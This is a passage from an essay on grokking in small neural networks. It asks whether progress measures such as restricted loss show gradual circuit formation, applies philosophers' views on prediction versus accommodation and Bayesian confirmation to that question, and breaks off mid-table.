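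In this model, distance to the final weights meets every condition that Nanda and colleagues set for a progress measure. It changes before accuracy jumps, it changes more smoothly than accuracy, and accuracy is a function of it. But no algorithm forms, so meeting these conditions is not enough to show that a mechanism is being built.

Test loss falls throughout training in the linear model, but in the modular-addition run that Nanda and colleagues studied, it stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. Because test loss is a continuous metric, the use of accuracy cannot fully explain the sudden improvement in that run.

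Even in modular addition, though, a quantity can move steadily through the delay without being necessary for grokking. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 and measured how evenly the outgoing weights were spread over the 256 neurons of a layer, where 1 means that all neurons have equal weight. With ordinary training, the value was 0.997 when the network had just fitted its training set, and between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time test accuracy reached 95 per cent. When they rescaled the learning signal so that every neuron received the same amount, the networks still grokked and used Fourier waves, but finished with a value of 0.99. The networks therefore didn't need to concentrate the computation in fewer neurons to grok, although the ordinary runs alone might suggest that they did.

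### A parity task where the lead almost disappeared

If growth can be sudden, there should be networks in which restricted loss gives hardly any warning, and Lin and Wang (2026) found some in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*. In their main task, a network classifies pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 47 by whether they have the same parity (both even or both odd). Of the 2,304 possible pairs, 267 appear in the training set, which consists of 304 random draws. The test set contains 1,024 examples drawn from the other pairs. The network has four hidden layers of 128 neurons. It fits the training data early, but its accuracy on the test pairs stays at chance for thousands of epochs.

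To build their version of restricted loss, Lin and Wang did not reverse-engineer the network. They knew the correct rule in advance, and on a 48 × 48 grid of all pairs its answers form a checkerboard. At each checkpoint they recorded the network's output *L* on the whole grid, subtracted its average, and calculated how strongly the result matched the checkerboard:

*a* = Σ (*L*(*i*, *j*) − average of *L*) × *R*(*i*, *j*), where *R*(*i*, *j*) = (−1)^(*i* + *j*)/48.

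The rule's share of the output is then *a* × *R*. Restricted loss is the loss on the test pairs using only this share and the average. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after subtracting this share from the full output.

They tried the measures on four runs, with random seeds 2, 4, 9 and 21. In each, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the entire plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. They evaluated the networks every 25 epochs at this stage, so the lead was about two measurements. Excluded loss kept falling and turned upwards only around the time of generalisation. Two measures modelled on the work of Barak and colleagues were no more useful. The first, the overall movement of the weights from their starting point, levelled off early. The second, the checkerboard's share of the activity in the last hidden layer, stayed near zero until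 the network generalised.

These results count against the general claim that restricted loss, once adapted to a known rule, reveals grokking well in advance. They also show that the measure's construction does not guarantee a long lead. The start and end of the curve were as predictable as in modular addition, but the path between them was completely different. The 8,000-epoch lead in Nanda and colleagues' run is therefore somewhat more impressive, since a measure of the same type can fail to give one.

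They are not evidence against Fourier multiplication, or against its gradual formation in the modular-addition network. The task and the network are different, and the checkerboard is the correct answer, not a mechanism found inside the network. Intermediate steps might have developed unseen. For example, a network could first compute the parity of each number and combine the two later. Lin and Wang identify the wave patterns that would correspond to the separate parities, but report only the combined pattern for the hidden layer.

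Lin and Wang's main experiment also gives good evidence that something was changing during the plateau. They raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. Early in the plateau, the size of the change in weight decay had no consistent relation to the shift in timing. Later, larger increases reliably brought generalisation forward and larger decreases delayed it. This ordering was in place roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90 per cent. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from a flat restricted loss that there was no hidden progress. The component that restricted loss tracks had not grown, but the training process had changed in a way that affected when that component would grow.

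The selection of runs limits what we can conclude from the failure about grokking in general. Only 105 of 1,000 runs on this task qualified for the main analysis. Each needed at least 5,000 epochs between fitting the training set and reaching 60 per cent test accuracy, and its test accuracy had to rise from 55 to 75 per cent in under 1,000 epochs. Lin and Wang chose these criteria, which favour sudden transitions, to get a clear plateau for their interventions. Four such runs cannot show how often the lead disappears.

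### Controls for the path of the curve

The parity runs show that restricted loss can fail on another task, but not how much of its early fall in modular addition is due to the five key frequencies. Measuring that requires repeating the calculation on the same checkpoints with other frequencies.

Restricted loss for the key frequencies needs to be compared with restricted loss for random ones, because memorisation alone can lower it a little. The calculation averages the logits over all 12,769 pairs, and 30 per cent of these are training pairs, which a memorising network gets right. If a network gave the right answer a margin of 20 on every training pair and had no preference on the others, keeping any five frequencies would produce a restricted loss of about 4.2 instead of 4.73, without any general mechanism. This effect is about equally large for all sets of five, so random sets provide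 a baseline for it. The evidence for the circuit is the gap between the curve for the key frequencies and the curves for the random ones, and the epoch at which the gap appears.

The random sets should come from the 51 frequencies that the finished network does not use, because nearly four in ten sets drawn from all 56 would contain at least one key frequency. The end of the comparison is again predictable, because the unused frequencies contribute almost nothing to the final logits and their restricted loss must return to about 4.73. The earlier behavior is harder to predict. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes networks for addition modulo 23 in which a noisy Fourier solution appears first and weight decay then prunes the surplus frequencies. If the same happened modulo 113, the restricted loss for some random sets might fall for a time and then rise. That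 would support the view that a wave-based solution forms gradually, but it would weaken the idea that the final five frequencies were special from the start.

Some frequencies might be easier to learn than others in every network, which would make random sets too weak a baseline. Using frequencies from another run guards against this. Nanda and colleagues describe two networks whose key frequencies don't overlap with the main run's 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and the other used 40, 44 and 53. Two more of their networks would be less suitable, since one shares frequency 52 with the main run and the other shares 42. Because the sets differ in size, a fair comparison would also use the same number of key frequencies from the main run.

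An untrained network is a weak control for restricted loss, which is bound to start near chance. It is a much more important control for measures with a trained component, such as a probe, a small model that learns to read some property from a network's internal activity. A flexible probe can find patterns that the network itself does not use. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues in which a sufficiently complex mapping could match even a randomly initialised network to a chosen causal model, and they recommend comparing every probe with one trained on random representations. Restricted loss is safer in this respect because the calculation that extracts the waves never uses the right answers.

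A network that memorises and never generalises is a harder test. Nanda and colleagues trained networks without weight decay, and in the typical run they show, the network did not grok and excluded loss did not rise. The measure could have given a false alarm there but did not, although one displayed run is weak evidence. Excluded loss is also hard to compute for such a run, because it requires removing the key frequencies, and a network that never forms the circuit has none of its own.

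The version of excluded loss that takes the largest value over all 56 frequencies avoids this problem because it uses no information from the end of the run. Its high final value therefore doesn't come from having picked the right frequencies, and the end of the curve could have failed to match the prediction, as well as the path. The final value would not have been high if the network had ended with a memorised solution, or with an algorithm that did not depend heavily on any single frequency.

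It has its own weakness, because the largest of 56 losses is high partly by luck. If the losses varied independently around a common average in a bell-shaped distribution, the largest would typically lie about 2.3 standard deviations above that average. A rise is therefore informative only when compared with the same maximum in a network that is merely memorising. Readers also cannot check this version's lead, because Nanda and colleagues left out its plots. There is some reason for caution about unshown plots, since *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), from another group, reports that its own indicator, which was based on a network's internal spectrum and did not require right answers, failed a confirmation test.

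The 56 separate losses also allow a sharper test than their maximum does. At epoch 5,000, one can record which frequency's removal raises the loss most, then check whether the finished network uses that frequency. It uses five of the 56, so a random guess would be right about 9 per cent of the time.

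## Deciding whether the order of discovery matters: positions in the philosophy of science

Suppose two teams publish identical restricted-loss curves from the same training run. The first team chose its formula and a rule for finding the key frequencies before training began. The second, like Nanda and colleagues, wrote the formula after seeing the training curve and reverse-engineering the trained network. Should a reader trust the first team's curve more?

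Many people feel that the order of discovery should matter. Douglas and Magnus illustrate this in *State of the field* with a scientist who secretly gathers her evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then announces the result as a forecast. She seems to have misled her colleagues about how strong her evidence is, as well as about when she gathered it. Predictivists think this reaction is sound but disagree about why.

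The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts philosophers' views in two ways. Strong predictivists hold that prediction is better in itself, while weak predictivists hold that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as that the author did not overadjust the theory. Either view can be global, covering every case, or local, covering only some. A weak predictivist can ignore the history of a measure whenever she can inspect the underlying feature directly.

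Two claims about the modular-addition network should be assessed separately, because evidence for one may not support the other. The mechanism claim is that the finished network adds by Fourier multiplication. The formation claim is that this circuit grew gradually for thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped.

### Mill and Keynes: the order is irrelevant

In the 1840s William Whewell argued that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and he found it strange that scientific thinkers cared about them. On his view, the two teams' curves are equally strong evidence.

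John Maynard Keynes agreed in 1921 and explained why prediction seems special. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it. If the data then agree, the hypothesis is supported by both that reason and the data, while a hypothesis made to fit the data is supported only by the data. The predicted hypothesis is therefore often better supported, but the extra support comes from the earlier reason. Keynes added that a mere guess gains no support from being made before the data were seen.

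Colin Howson later put this in terms of probability. His argument compares two explanatory frameworks that are equally probable at the start. One implies the evidence without adjustment, while the other has an adjustable number that its supporters set so that the evidence follows. The adjusted version makes a more specific claim than its framework, so it starts out less probable. Since both versions imply the evidence, the one that needed no adjustment remains more probable.

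Keynes would ask what reasons there are to trust restricted loss apart from its early fall, and there are good ones. Nanda and colleagues derived the measure from the weights of the finished network, and the same ablation had already worked there. There is less support for the formation claim, since the team arrived at it by looking at the curves. None of this depends on the order of discovery. But on Keynes's view, history is irrelevant only to someone who has all the evidence, including the results of any measures the team tried and did not publish.

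According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage over prediction because people are less likely to have manipulated data that existed before the hypothesis. This applies to checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues saved the weights before anyone had defined restricted loss, so nobody could have adjusted the run to make the measure look good. A team with its measure ready in advance could drop runs that came out badly without reporting them. But when the weights come first, someone can still tailor the measure to them.

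### Giere: evidence used in construction gives no support

Ronald Giere took the opposite extreme in 1984. He argued that if a scientist uses known facts to build a hypothesis, their fit with the hypothesis is no evidence for it, because the facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Philosophers call this the null support thesis. It would severely weaken the case for the mechanism claim, because Nanda inferred the algorithm from the final weights, so those weights could not count as evidence for it.

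Howson answered with the example of an urn of black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Someone draws 1,000 tickets, putting each one back, and 620 are black. She then proposes that 62 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black, give or take 3 percentage points. She built this hypothesis entirely from the draws, yet they support it very well, provided that every ticket was equally likely to be drawn each time.

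Howson also explained where he thought Giere went wrong. Once a hypothesis has definite content, whether a given set of facts contradicts it is not a matter of chance. Chance enters through the experiment, which could have turned out differently. If 300 of the draws had been black, they would have contradicted the same hypothesis about the urn.

Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, thinks this reply misreads Giere, whom she takes to be talking about the whole procedure. She accepts that someone who always builds a hypothesis from the data will get a fit no matter what. But "no matter what" can mean "whatever the data turn out to be" or "whether or not the hypothesis is true", and only the second would make the fit worthless.

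Her simplest example is the average test score of the students in her logic class. She adds the scores, divides by the number of students and gets 1121. This method always gives an average that fits the scores, and the average is never wrong. In a more realistic case, a pollster finds that 45 per cent of a sample approve of the president and reports 45 per cent, give or take 3 points. The report always fits the sample, but with a standard margin of error it misses the true figure only about one time in 20.

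The search for key frequencies resembles the poll. Picking the five largest frequencies in a network always produces a list of five, but the list may not describe the network well. Nanda and colleagues found that cosines at their five frequencies accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. If the same activity had been spread evenly over all 56 frequencies, any five would have accounted for about 9 per cent. The final weights could therefore have counted against the mechanism claim, even though the researchers used them to arrive at it.

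Even Giere could accept some of the evidence from the finished network. When the team deleted the ten directions belonging to the key frequencies, the loss rose above chance level, though it could have turned out otherwise. As long as the team did not use those deletions to choose the frequencies, the result counts as support under the null support thesis.

### Worrall: what a fitted parameter can support

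John Worrall keeps part of Giere's idea but applies it more selectively. He divides a scientific theory into a general core and free parameters, which are quantities the core does not fix. His standard example is the wave theory of light. Its core is the claim that light is a wave, which does not determine the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. To find it, a physicist shines the light through two slits, measures the spacing of the bright and dark bands, and calculates the wavelength from the spacing.

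The bands support the specific theory that sodium light has this wavelength, but only for someone who already accepts that light is a wave. They do not support the wave theory itself, because a different spacing would have given a different wavelength. But the physicist can now use the calculated wavelength to predict the bands from a single slit. If that prediction succeeds, it supports both the specific theory and the general one, even for someone who did not already accept that light is a wave.

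Votsis (2014), in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, explains that Worrall does not regard conditional support as real support because it is too easy to obtain. For example, Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that Venus was once a comet whose close passes caused catastrophes on Earth. Many cultures had left no record of these catastrophes, so he added that those cultures had been too traumatised to write anything down. The missing records support this version of the theory only for people who already believe in the comet.

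Worrall's scheme fits the key frequencies well. The general theory is that networks trained in this way add by Fourier multiplication at a handful of frequencies. The choice of frequencies is a free parameter that differs from run to run. If the general theory is right, we can read each run's frequencies from its final weights. Applied strictly, Worrall's rule implies that five runs, each with its own fitted list of frequencies, give the general theory no support.

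That is too strict, as an amendment by Gerhard Schurz shows. In *Introduction*, Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz (2014) summarise the amendment as the claim that an outcome cannot confirm a general theory that could be fitted to every possible outcome of the experiment. This is because the probability of a theory before an experiment is a weighted average of its probabilities after each possible outcome, so the outcomes cannot all raise it. Fourier multiplication at a few frequencies could not have been fitted to a network that spread its activity evenly over all 56 frequencies. The general theory therefore gains some support from the fact that each run used only a handful of frequencies, but none from the fact that one run used frequency 14 and another used frequency 9.

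On Worrall's rules, which require the theory to imply the evidence, the early fall in restricted loss cannot support the mechanism claim. The team fixed the frequencies at epoch 40,000 and then used them to calculate restricted loss at earlier checkpoints, such as epoch 5,000. Fourier multiplication with those frequencies filled in implies nothing about epoch 5,000. The single-slit experiment also uses a parameter fixed beforehand, but there the wave theory, with its wavelength filled in, implies where the bands will fall.

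It can support the formation claim, but that claim has free parameters too. The team fitted the dates of circuit formation to the curves. Apart from those dates, the claim is only that there was a long lead, and nobody had said beforehand how long it needed to be. In Lin and Wang's parity networks, the lead was only about 50 epochs. If a supporter of gradual formation would have accepted that too, the claim could have been fitted to nearly any curve, and Schurz's argument would apply to it.

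Votsis objects that Worrall's rules make support depend on accidents. Suppose either of two separate, equally good data sets is enough to fix the same parameter. Whichever set a scientist happens to use, only the other gives unconditional support, even though the theory and the total evidence are the same in both cases. Worrall replies that the total support is also the same, since one set always remains to confirm the theory. Votsis answers that the rules still lead to contradictory judgments about each set.

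The problem would arise for any grokked network. Cleanup in the main run was over by epoch 14,000. If the weights at epochs 20,000 and 40,000 give the same list of frequencies, it is arbitrary which checkpoint supplies the list and which serves as the check. Worrall's reply seems good enough for judging how well supported the theory is overall, but it gives no reason to treat either checkpoint as better evidence than the other.

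### Prediction as a sign of something else

Patrick Maher's 1988 coin example is the best-known argument that successful prediction is evidence of a reliable method. One person watches 99 tosses with no obvious pattern, recites the results, and predicts that toss 100 will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 results before the first toss, also ending with heads, and is right about the first 99. Almost everyone would trust the second person more about toss 100. Reciting known results is not evidence of any method, but the probability of guessing 99 tosses by luck is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1 in 600 billion billion billion, so the second person is much more likely to have a reliable method than to have been lucky.

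Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. In that case, we trust both people about equally when they continue the pattern. Lange concluded that the real issue in Maher's example is whether the parts of the hypothesis belong together, not the order of events. When the parts belong together, success with some of them is a reason to expect success with the rest. Douglas and Magnus report a different problem, raised by Eric Barnes, that if enough people try to forecast coin tosses, somebody will succeed by luck, and the successful forecaster looks more like a lottery winner. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, adds that we know nothing about how either person arrived at the sequence, whereas scientists normally publish their theories and evidence.

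Maher's argument about successful forecasters does not apply to Nanda and colleagues. If Nanda remembers the order correctly, nobody knew the early values of restricted loss when he wrote the formula, so the values were new evidence. But Maher's argument needs a prediction, and Nanda is not known to have said what the values would be.

Lange's point is more useful here. Restricted loss uses the same ablation at epoch 5,000 as at epoch 40,000, so its success on the finished network is a reason to take it seriously earlier in training. The phase boundaries have no such connection to the rest of the account, since one could move them by a thousand epochs without changing anything else in it.

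Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. Her theory may fit the data because she designed it to fit, or because her way of choosing theories is well aimed at the truth. When we can rule out design, the fit is evidence of good aim. White considers this a form of strong predictivism, because even fully informed scientists cannot tell exactly how reliable their own methods are.

His argument extends easily from theories to measures. Nanda either tried measures until he found one that moves before the jump, or he had a sound way of finding quantities that follow the circuit. His remark that he had many progress measures, all of which showed progress before grokking, counts against the first explanation. But if everything he tried moved early, early movement may be common among measures, and then the early fall of restricted loss is not strong evidence for this particular circuit.

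### Overfitting

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober have a more specific reason to distrust accommodation, which is the risk of overfitting. Real data contain noise, and a curve with enough adjustable terms to pass through every data point will follow the noise as well as the pattern, so it will predict new points badly. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory from the first part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie builds hers from all of it. Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and Annie has given no such evidence about her own theory.

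They don't conclude that Penny's theory is always the better one. If we can see both theories, we can estimate directly how well each will predict. One way is the Akaike Information Criterion, which scores a family of curves by

ln P(data | best-fitting curve in the family) − *k*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. Each extra parameter costs one point, so it has to make the data at least 2.7 times more probable to be worth including. Once we have the scores, it makes no difference who predicted what. The history matters only when we cannot see the theories or do not know how their authors chose them, so this predictivism is both weak and local.

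The list of key frequencies carries little risk of overfitting. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies from 56, but the list has to account for 113 logits on each of 12,769 pairs, or about 1.4 million numbers. Even though those numbers are far from independent, noise is very unlikely to produce a fit that good. The risk is greater for the lead, which is a single number per run, and the team displayed only a few runs. Someone who chooses a formula and a threshold while looking at so few curves could easily fit their peculiarities.

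We cannot use the Akaike score to settle how serious this is, because nobody knows *k*, the number of adjustable parameters. Douglas and Magnus point out that this number depends on how we group curves into families. A curve with ten coefficients has only one adjustable parameter if we treat the other nine as fixed from the start. Restricted loss has the same problem. It has no adjustable parameters if the five frequencies are part of the formula, and five if the team fitted them to the run. If we also count the choice of this formula over others, nobody knows what the total should be.

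Syrjänen doubts that prediction is the right way to prevent overfitting, because more data works at least as well. A model fitted to 500 data points is more trustworthy than one fitted to 100 and then tested on another 100. According to Syrjänen, successful prediction has a modest advantage only when we know little about how a model was made, the sample is small, and it is unclear whether there is a real effect. All three conditions hold to some extent here. The formula is public but the search for it is not, there are only a few runs, and the lead is 8,000 epochs on one task and about 50 on another. So prediction has some value in this case even on Syrjänen's argument, which was meant to weaken predictivism.

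Syrjänen also gives an example in which the origin of the data mattered. Liem and colleagues built a model that estimates people's age from brain scans. They repeatedly hid part of their data, fitted the model to the rest and tested it on the hidden part, which gave an average error of about four years. The error was twice as large on scans from another country and a different scanner. The hidden scans were new to the model each time, but they shared the peculiarities of the original collection. Training runs that differ only in their random starting point may be too similar in the same way.

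Barnes, who raised the lottery objection to Maher, thinks the evidence a scientist relied on when she publicly endorsed a theory matters, and how she built the theory does not. If she endorsed it without relying on a certain result, and the result then agrees with the theory, her success supports the background beliefs that made her confident. This criterion is practical because the date of a public statement is much easier to establish than what someone had in mind. It gives Nanda and colleagues no such support from the main run, since they already had the curves when they first made their account public. But Barnes also counts the judgement of credible experts as evidence, so the DeepMind researcher who independently found the same algorithm adds some support to the mechanism claim, though not to the formation claim.

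### Mayo: would the test have exposed the error?

Mayo thinks the debate about novelty is really about how severely a hypothesis has been tested. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the evidence well and would probably have fitted worse if it were false. People object to using the same evidence to build and test a hypothesis because this often, but not always, makes the test less severe. When someone dented her car, Mayo looked for a car model whose tail fin matched the dent. She built her hypothesis from the dent, and the dent was still excellent evidence for it, because hardly anything else could have left that shape.

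New evidence, on the other hand, can be weak. Mayo cites the historian Stephen Brush, who found that Mercury's orbit was stronger evidence for Einstein's theory than the bending of starlight, because it was old. Astronomers had tried for years to explain the orbit in Newton's terms and failed. When the bending of light was first observed, someone might still have found a Newtonian explanation.

Worrall rejects the example of the class average, arguing that the average follows from the scores by definition, so it is not a real hypothesis and nothing could have refuted it. Votsis sides with Mayo. If somebody had guessed 1121 from experience with other logic classes, we would check the guess by averaging the scores, and we would say that the scores supported it if the result was 1121. It is hard to see why the same scores should stop supporting the same statement because a different person calculated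 it from them first.

Severity does explain why searching through many possibilities is dangerous. Mayo discusses a study, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. The same could happen with progress measures. If a researcher tries 20 useless measures, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of moving early by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 88 per cent.

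By this standard, the mechanism claim has passed a severe test, because deleting the key frequencies would probably not have ruined the network's performance if it had been adding in some other way. The formation claim has passed a weaker test. The parity networks show that the long lead was not guaranteed, but without curves for other frequencies we cannot tell how much of the early fall required a growing circuit.

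Douglas and Magnus object that severity is often impossible to judge, because judging it requires knowing every source of error. They argue that a successful prediction gives some protection against errors nobody has thought of. Prediction also guards against overfitting, brings new evidence to a theory and gives us reason to trust the methods behind it, and they think no single substitute could provide all these benefits. Their objection is weaker for small networks than for most sciences, since researchers can rerun the training with one thing changed. It still applies to some extent, because researchers can only control for errors they suspect.

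### When the instrument came last

All these philosophers discuss a theorist who may have shaped a theory to fit the evidence. Restricted loss raises a different problem, because Nanda built the measure after arriving at Fourier multiplication, knowing what he hoped to see. He did not shape Fourier multiplication to fit the measure's early values, which nobody had yet calculated.

Mayo quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that when a theorist makes a true prediction, she does not know the result of the experiment, but the experimenter does know what the theory predicts. Brush complained of a double standard, in which philosophers suspect theorists of adjusting their theories but trust observers not to adjust their observations. With a progress measure, the same people usually act as both theorist and experimenter.

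The 1919 eclipse observations show how scientists can use the same data to calibrate an instrument and to test a theory. Einstein's theory made a new prediction, that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, while a Newtonian calculation gave 0.87. To measure the bending, astronomers compared photographs taken during the eclipse with photographs of the same stars at night, but the two never lined up exactly. They therefore used the eclipse photographs to estimate the misalignment and the change in scale along with the bending. The results were 1.98 arcseconds from Sobral in Brazil, with a standard error of 0.18, and 1.61 from the island of Principe, with a standard error of 0.45.

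A second telescope at Sobral gave a result close to Newton's value, and the astronomers discarded it. That looks like adjustment after the fact, and the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour criticised it. Mayo defends the decision. The observers' notes from three o'clock on the morning after the eclipse recorded that the telescope had gone out of focus and that its pictures might be of little use. The night pictures needed to measure any bending were not taken until July, so the observers distrusted the telescope because of the blur, not because of its result. The result also depended on a guess about the blur, since one astronomer calculated that the same pictures would give 1.54 if the bad focus had left the scale unchanged. The dispute has continued, and Robert Hudson has argued that there were legitimate reasons to question the decision.

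The eclipse instruments were trustworthy for two reasons that do not apply to restricted loss. First, the telescopes did not depend on Einstein's theory to work, whereas restricted loss keeps exactly the waves that matter under the proposed mechanism. Second, the astronomers had also photographed a different group of stars, far from the Sun, with the same equipment and found no displacement, so the equipment was not producing the effect. The equivalent for restricted loss would be the controls with unused frequencies and with networks that never generalise.

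Mayo's account applies to instruments unchanged, because she judges the whole procedure that leads from the data to the conclusion. Douglas and Magnus's account also covers instruments. They distinguish a theory from the framework around it, which includes assumptions about how equipment works, and argue that repeated predictive success supports the framework. If restricted loss kept giving long leads on new networks, that would be evidence for the measure as well as for gradual formation. White's account and Hitchcock and Sober's account need only a small extension to count the choices that went into the measure along with those that went into the theory. Barnes would have to ask when someone endorsed the measure as a valid guide to the circuit, rather than when someone endorsed the theory.

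Giere's and Worrall's rules need a more serious amendment. Both concern only whether the evidence was used to build the theory, so a researcher with a finished theory could design ten measures, publish only the one that gave the desired result, and break neither rule. We can fix this by treating "restricted loss follows the growth of the circuit" as a separate hypothesis and applying the rules to it and the theory together. The formula and the frequencies then count as fitted parameters. The training curve counts as partly used, because Nanda learned from it which stretch of training his measure should explain.

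Votsis also counts such supporting assumptions as part of a hypothesis, but he concludes that the same evidence must give the same support to the same hypothesis and assumptions, whoever thought of them first. Every true, non-trivial consequence of a hypothesis confirms it to some degree, because it would have refuted the hypothesis if it had been false. A contrived hypothesis is flawed because its parts are unrelated, so support for one part does not spread to the others. On this view, our two teams' curves are equally good evidence, which seems right if the curves are the only evidence. But a reader of the second team's paper also knows that the team may have discarded other measures, which is evidence about how easily such a curve can be found.

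### Verdicts on the modular-addition study

| Position | Do the final weights support Fourier multiplication? | Does the early fall of restricted loss support gradual formation? |
|---|---|---|
| Mill and Keynes | Yes | Yes, as far as there are separate reasons to trust the measure |
| Giere | No, except for ablations that played no part in finding the frequencies | Yes under the original rule. Much less once the rule covers the measure. |
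| Worrall, with Schurz's amendment | Only the small number of frequencies does. Which ones they are does not matter. | Only the length of the lead does, and nobody had specified it |
| Maher and Barnes | Yes, but less than a successful forecast would | Yes, but without the extra credit for a forecast |
| White, Hitchcock and Sober | Yes, since overfitting is unlikely | Uncertain, since nobody recorded the search for measures |
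| Mayo | Yes, strongly | Somewhat, until someone runs the controls |
| Votsis | Yes | Yes, as much as if the measure had come first |

The sharpest disagreement in the table, over the final weights, makes little practical difference. Only Giere dismisses them, the urn example is a convincing reply to him, and even he could accept the ablations. The disagreement over the early fall matters more. A follower of Keynes or Votsis can accept the curve as it stands and then ask about rival explanations. Someone persuaded by White, or by Hitchcock and Sober, will first want to know how many measures Nanda tried, and there is no record of that.

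On all of these philosophers' views, neither the two ends of the restricted-loss curve nor the phase boundaries support gradual formation over sudden formation, and the training curve alone does not support Fourier multiplication. The main evidence for gradual formation is therefore the path of restricted loss between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. The strength of this evidence depends on how probable such a path would have been if the circuit had formed suddenly.

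## Calculating how much the curve confirms the mechanism

The 8,000-epoch lead of restricted loss was more likely if the formation claim is right and the circuit formed gradually than if it formed suddenly. How much the curve should change a reader's mind depends on the ratio of those two probabilities.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50 per cent means odds of 1, or even odds, and 80 per cent means odds of 4. Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence E on the odds of a hypothesis H:

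odds after E = odds before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one converts them to a probability.

*Putting on the Garber Style?* (Howson, 2017) uses an example to show that the ratio alone does not measure support. Suppose 100 tosses of a coin give 53 heads. If the coin is fair, the probability of exactly 53 heads is about 7 per cent. A rival hypothesis, that there were 53 heads and most of the moon is made of green cheese, makes the result certain. The ratio favours the rival by about 15 to 1, but the rival's prior odds were so close to zero that its odds are still close to zero after the tosses.

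The dates that Nanda and colleagues fitted to the curves have a milder form of the same defect. Adding them to the formation claim makes the restricted-loss curve more probable but lowers the claim's initial odds.

### Evidence that everyone already knows

In 1980 Clark Glymour pointed out a problem with applying this rule to known facts. If someone is certain of E, its probability for them is 1 whether H is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and E cannot confirm H. Yet physicists took Mercury's orbit, which they had known about for decades, as strong confirmation of general relativity. The same problem arises for progress measures. Nanda and colleagues knew the training curve before they had a hypothesis, and anyone who has read their paper now also knows the restricted-loss curve.

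Howson's first answer, from 1984, was to imagine not knowing E and ask how much learning it would then raise the probability of H. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, report several objections from Ellery Eells. There may be no fact about what someone would have believed without E, and people might never have thought of H without it. The second problem is plainly a risk here, since Nanda took up the network because of its puzzling training curve. Eells added that knowing E might once have saved the person's life, in which case they would be dead without it and have no degree of belief in H.

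By 2017 Howson had given up this answer. He now thought that if people's probabilities are supposed to express their actual beliefs, it is inconsistent for them to pretend not to know something. He turned to an older, objective version of the theory, in which P(E if H is true) depends only on H and on stated background information that leaves E out, so what anybody knows is irrelevant. General relativity yields Mercury's excess motion to within the error of observation, so the evidence has a probability close to 1 on Einstein's theory. On the classical theory the excess should be zero, and the observed value differs from zero by nine times its uncertainty. The ratio of the two probabilities is enormous, and it was the same before and after Einstein did the calculation.

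Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, leave the probability of the known fact at 1 and look for something else that scientists learned. Daniel Garber had suggested in 1983 that Einstein's discovery that his theory implied Mercury's motion did the confirming, not the motion itself. Hartmann and Fitelson broaden this to learning that H adequately explains the evidence. They prove that this raises the probability of H under four conditions:

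- H is more probable if it alone explains the evidence than if neither it nor its best competitor does;
- H is more probable if it alone explains the evidence than if only the competitor does;
- H is more probable if both explain the evidence than if only the competitor does;
- H is at least as probable if both explain the evidence as if neither does.

Eva and Hartmann noticed that these conditions still allow the probability of H to fall when a scientist learns that H explains the evidence and its competitor does not. They rule this out by requiring H to be equally probable in the two cases of the last condition. They then offer a simpler model with a single proposition, that H is the only available hypothesis that accounts for the evidence. Suppose H has a probability of 0.8 if that proposition is true and 0.3 if it is false. If the scientist's confidence in the proposition rises from 0.2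 to 0.6, the probability of H rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

Philosophers have not settled the matter. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that Hartmann and Fitelson's solution and a similar one by Jan Sprenger are either unsound or under-motivated. Howson objects that in such solutions a logical discovery confirms general relativity, whereas physicists thought that Mercury's orbit confirmed it.

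Howson's later approach is more useful for comparing studies of progress measures because it depends on how networks behave rather than on somebody's state of mind. Experiments can help to estimate how often a measure would lead if the proposed circuit had not been growing.

### One measure, or the best of five

Suppose, for illustration, that a measure leads grokking with probability 0.9 if the formation claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. "Leads" needs a definite threshold, such as moving at least 1,000 epochs before the jump. Otherwise, the 50-epoch lead that Lin and Wang found in their parity networks would also count as a success. If the measure leads, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so someone who started at even odds should now be 82 per cent confident that the claim is true.

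Now suppose that the researchers had five independent measures and reported any one that led. The reader learns only that at least one of the five did. The probability of this is 1 − 0.1⁵, or almost exactly 1, if the claim is true, and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67 if it is false. The ratio falls to about 1.5 and the reader's confidence to 60 per cent.

| Measures tried | P(at least one leads if the claim is false) | Likelihood ratio | Confidence from even odds |
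|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 82% |
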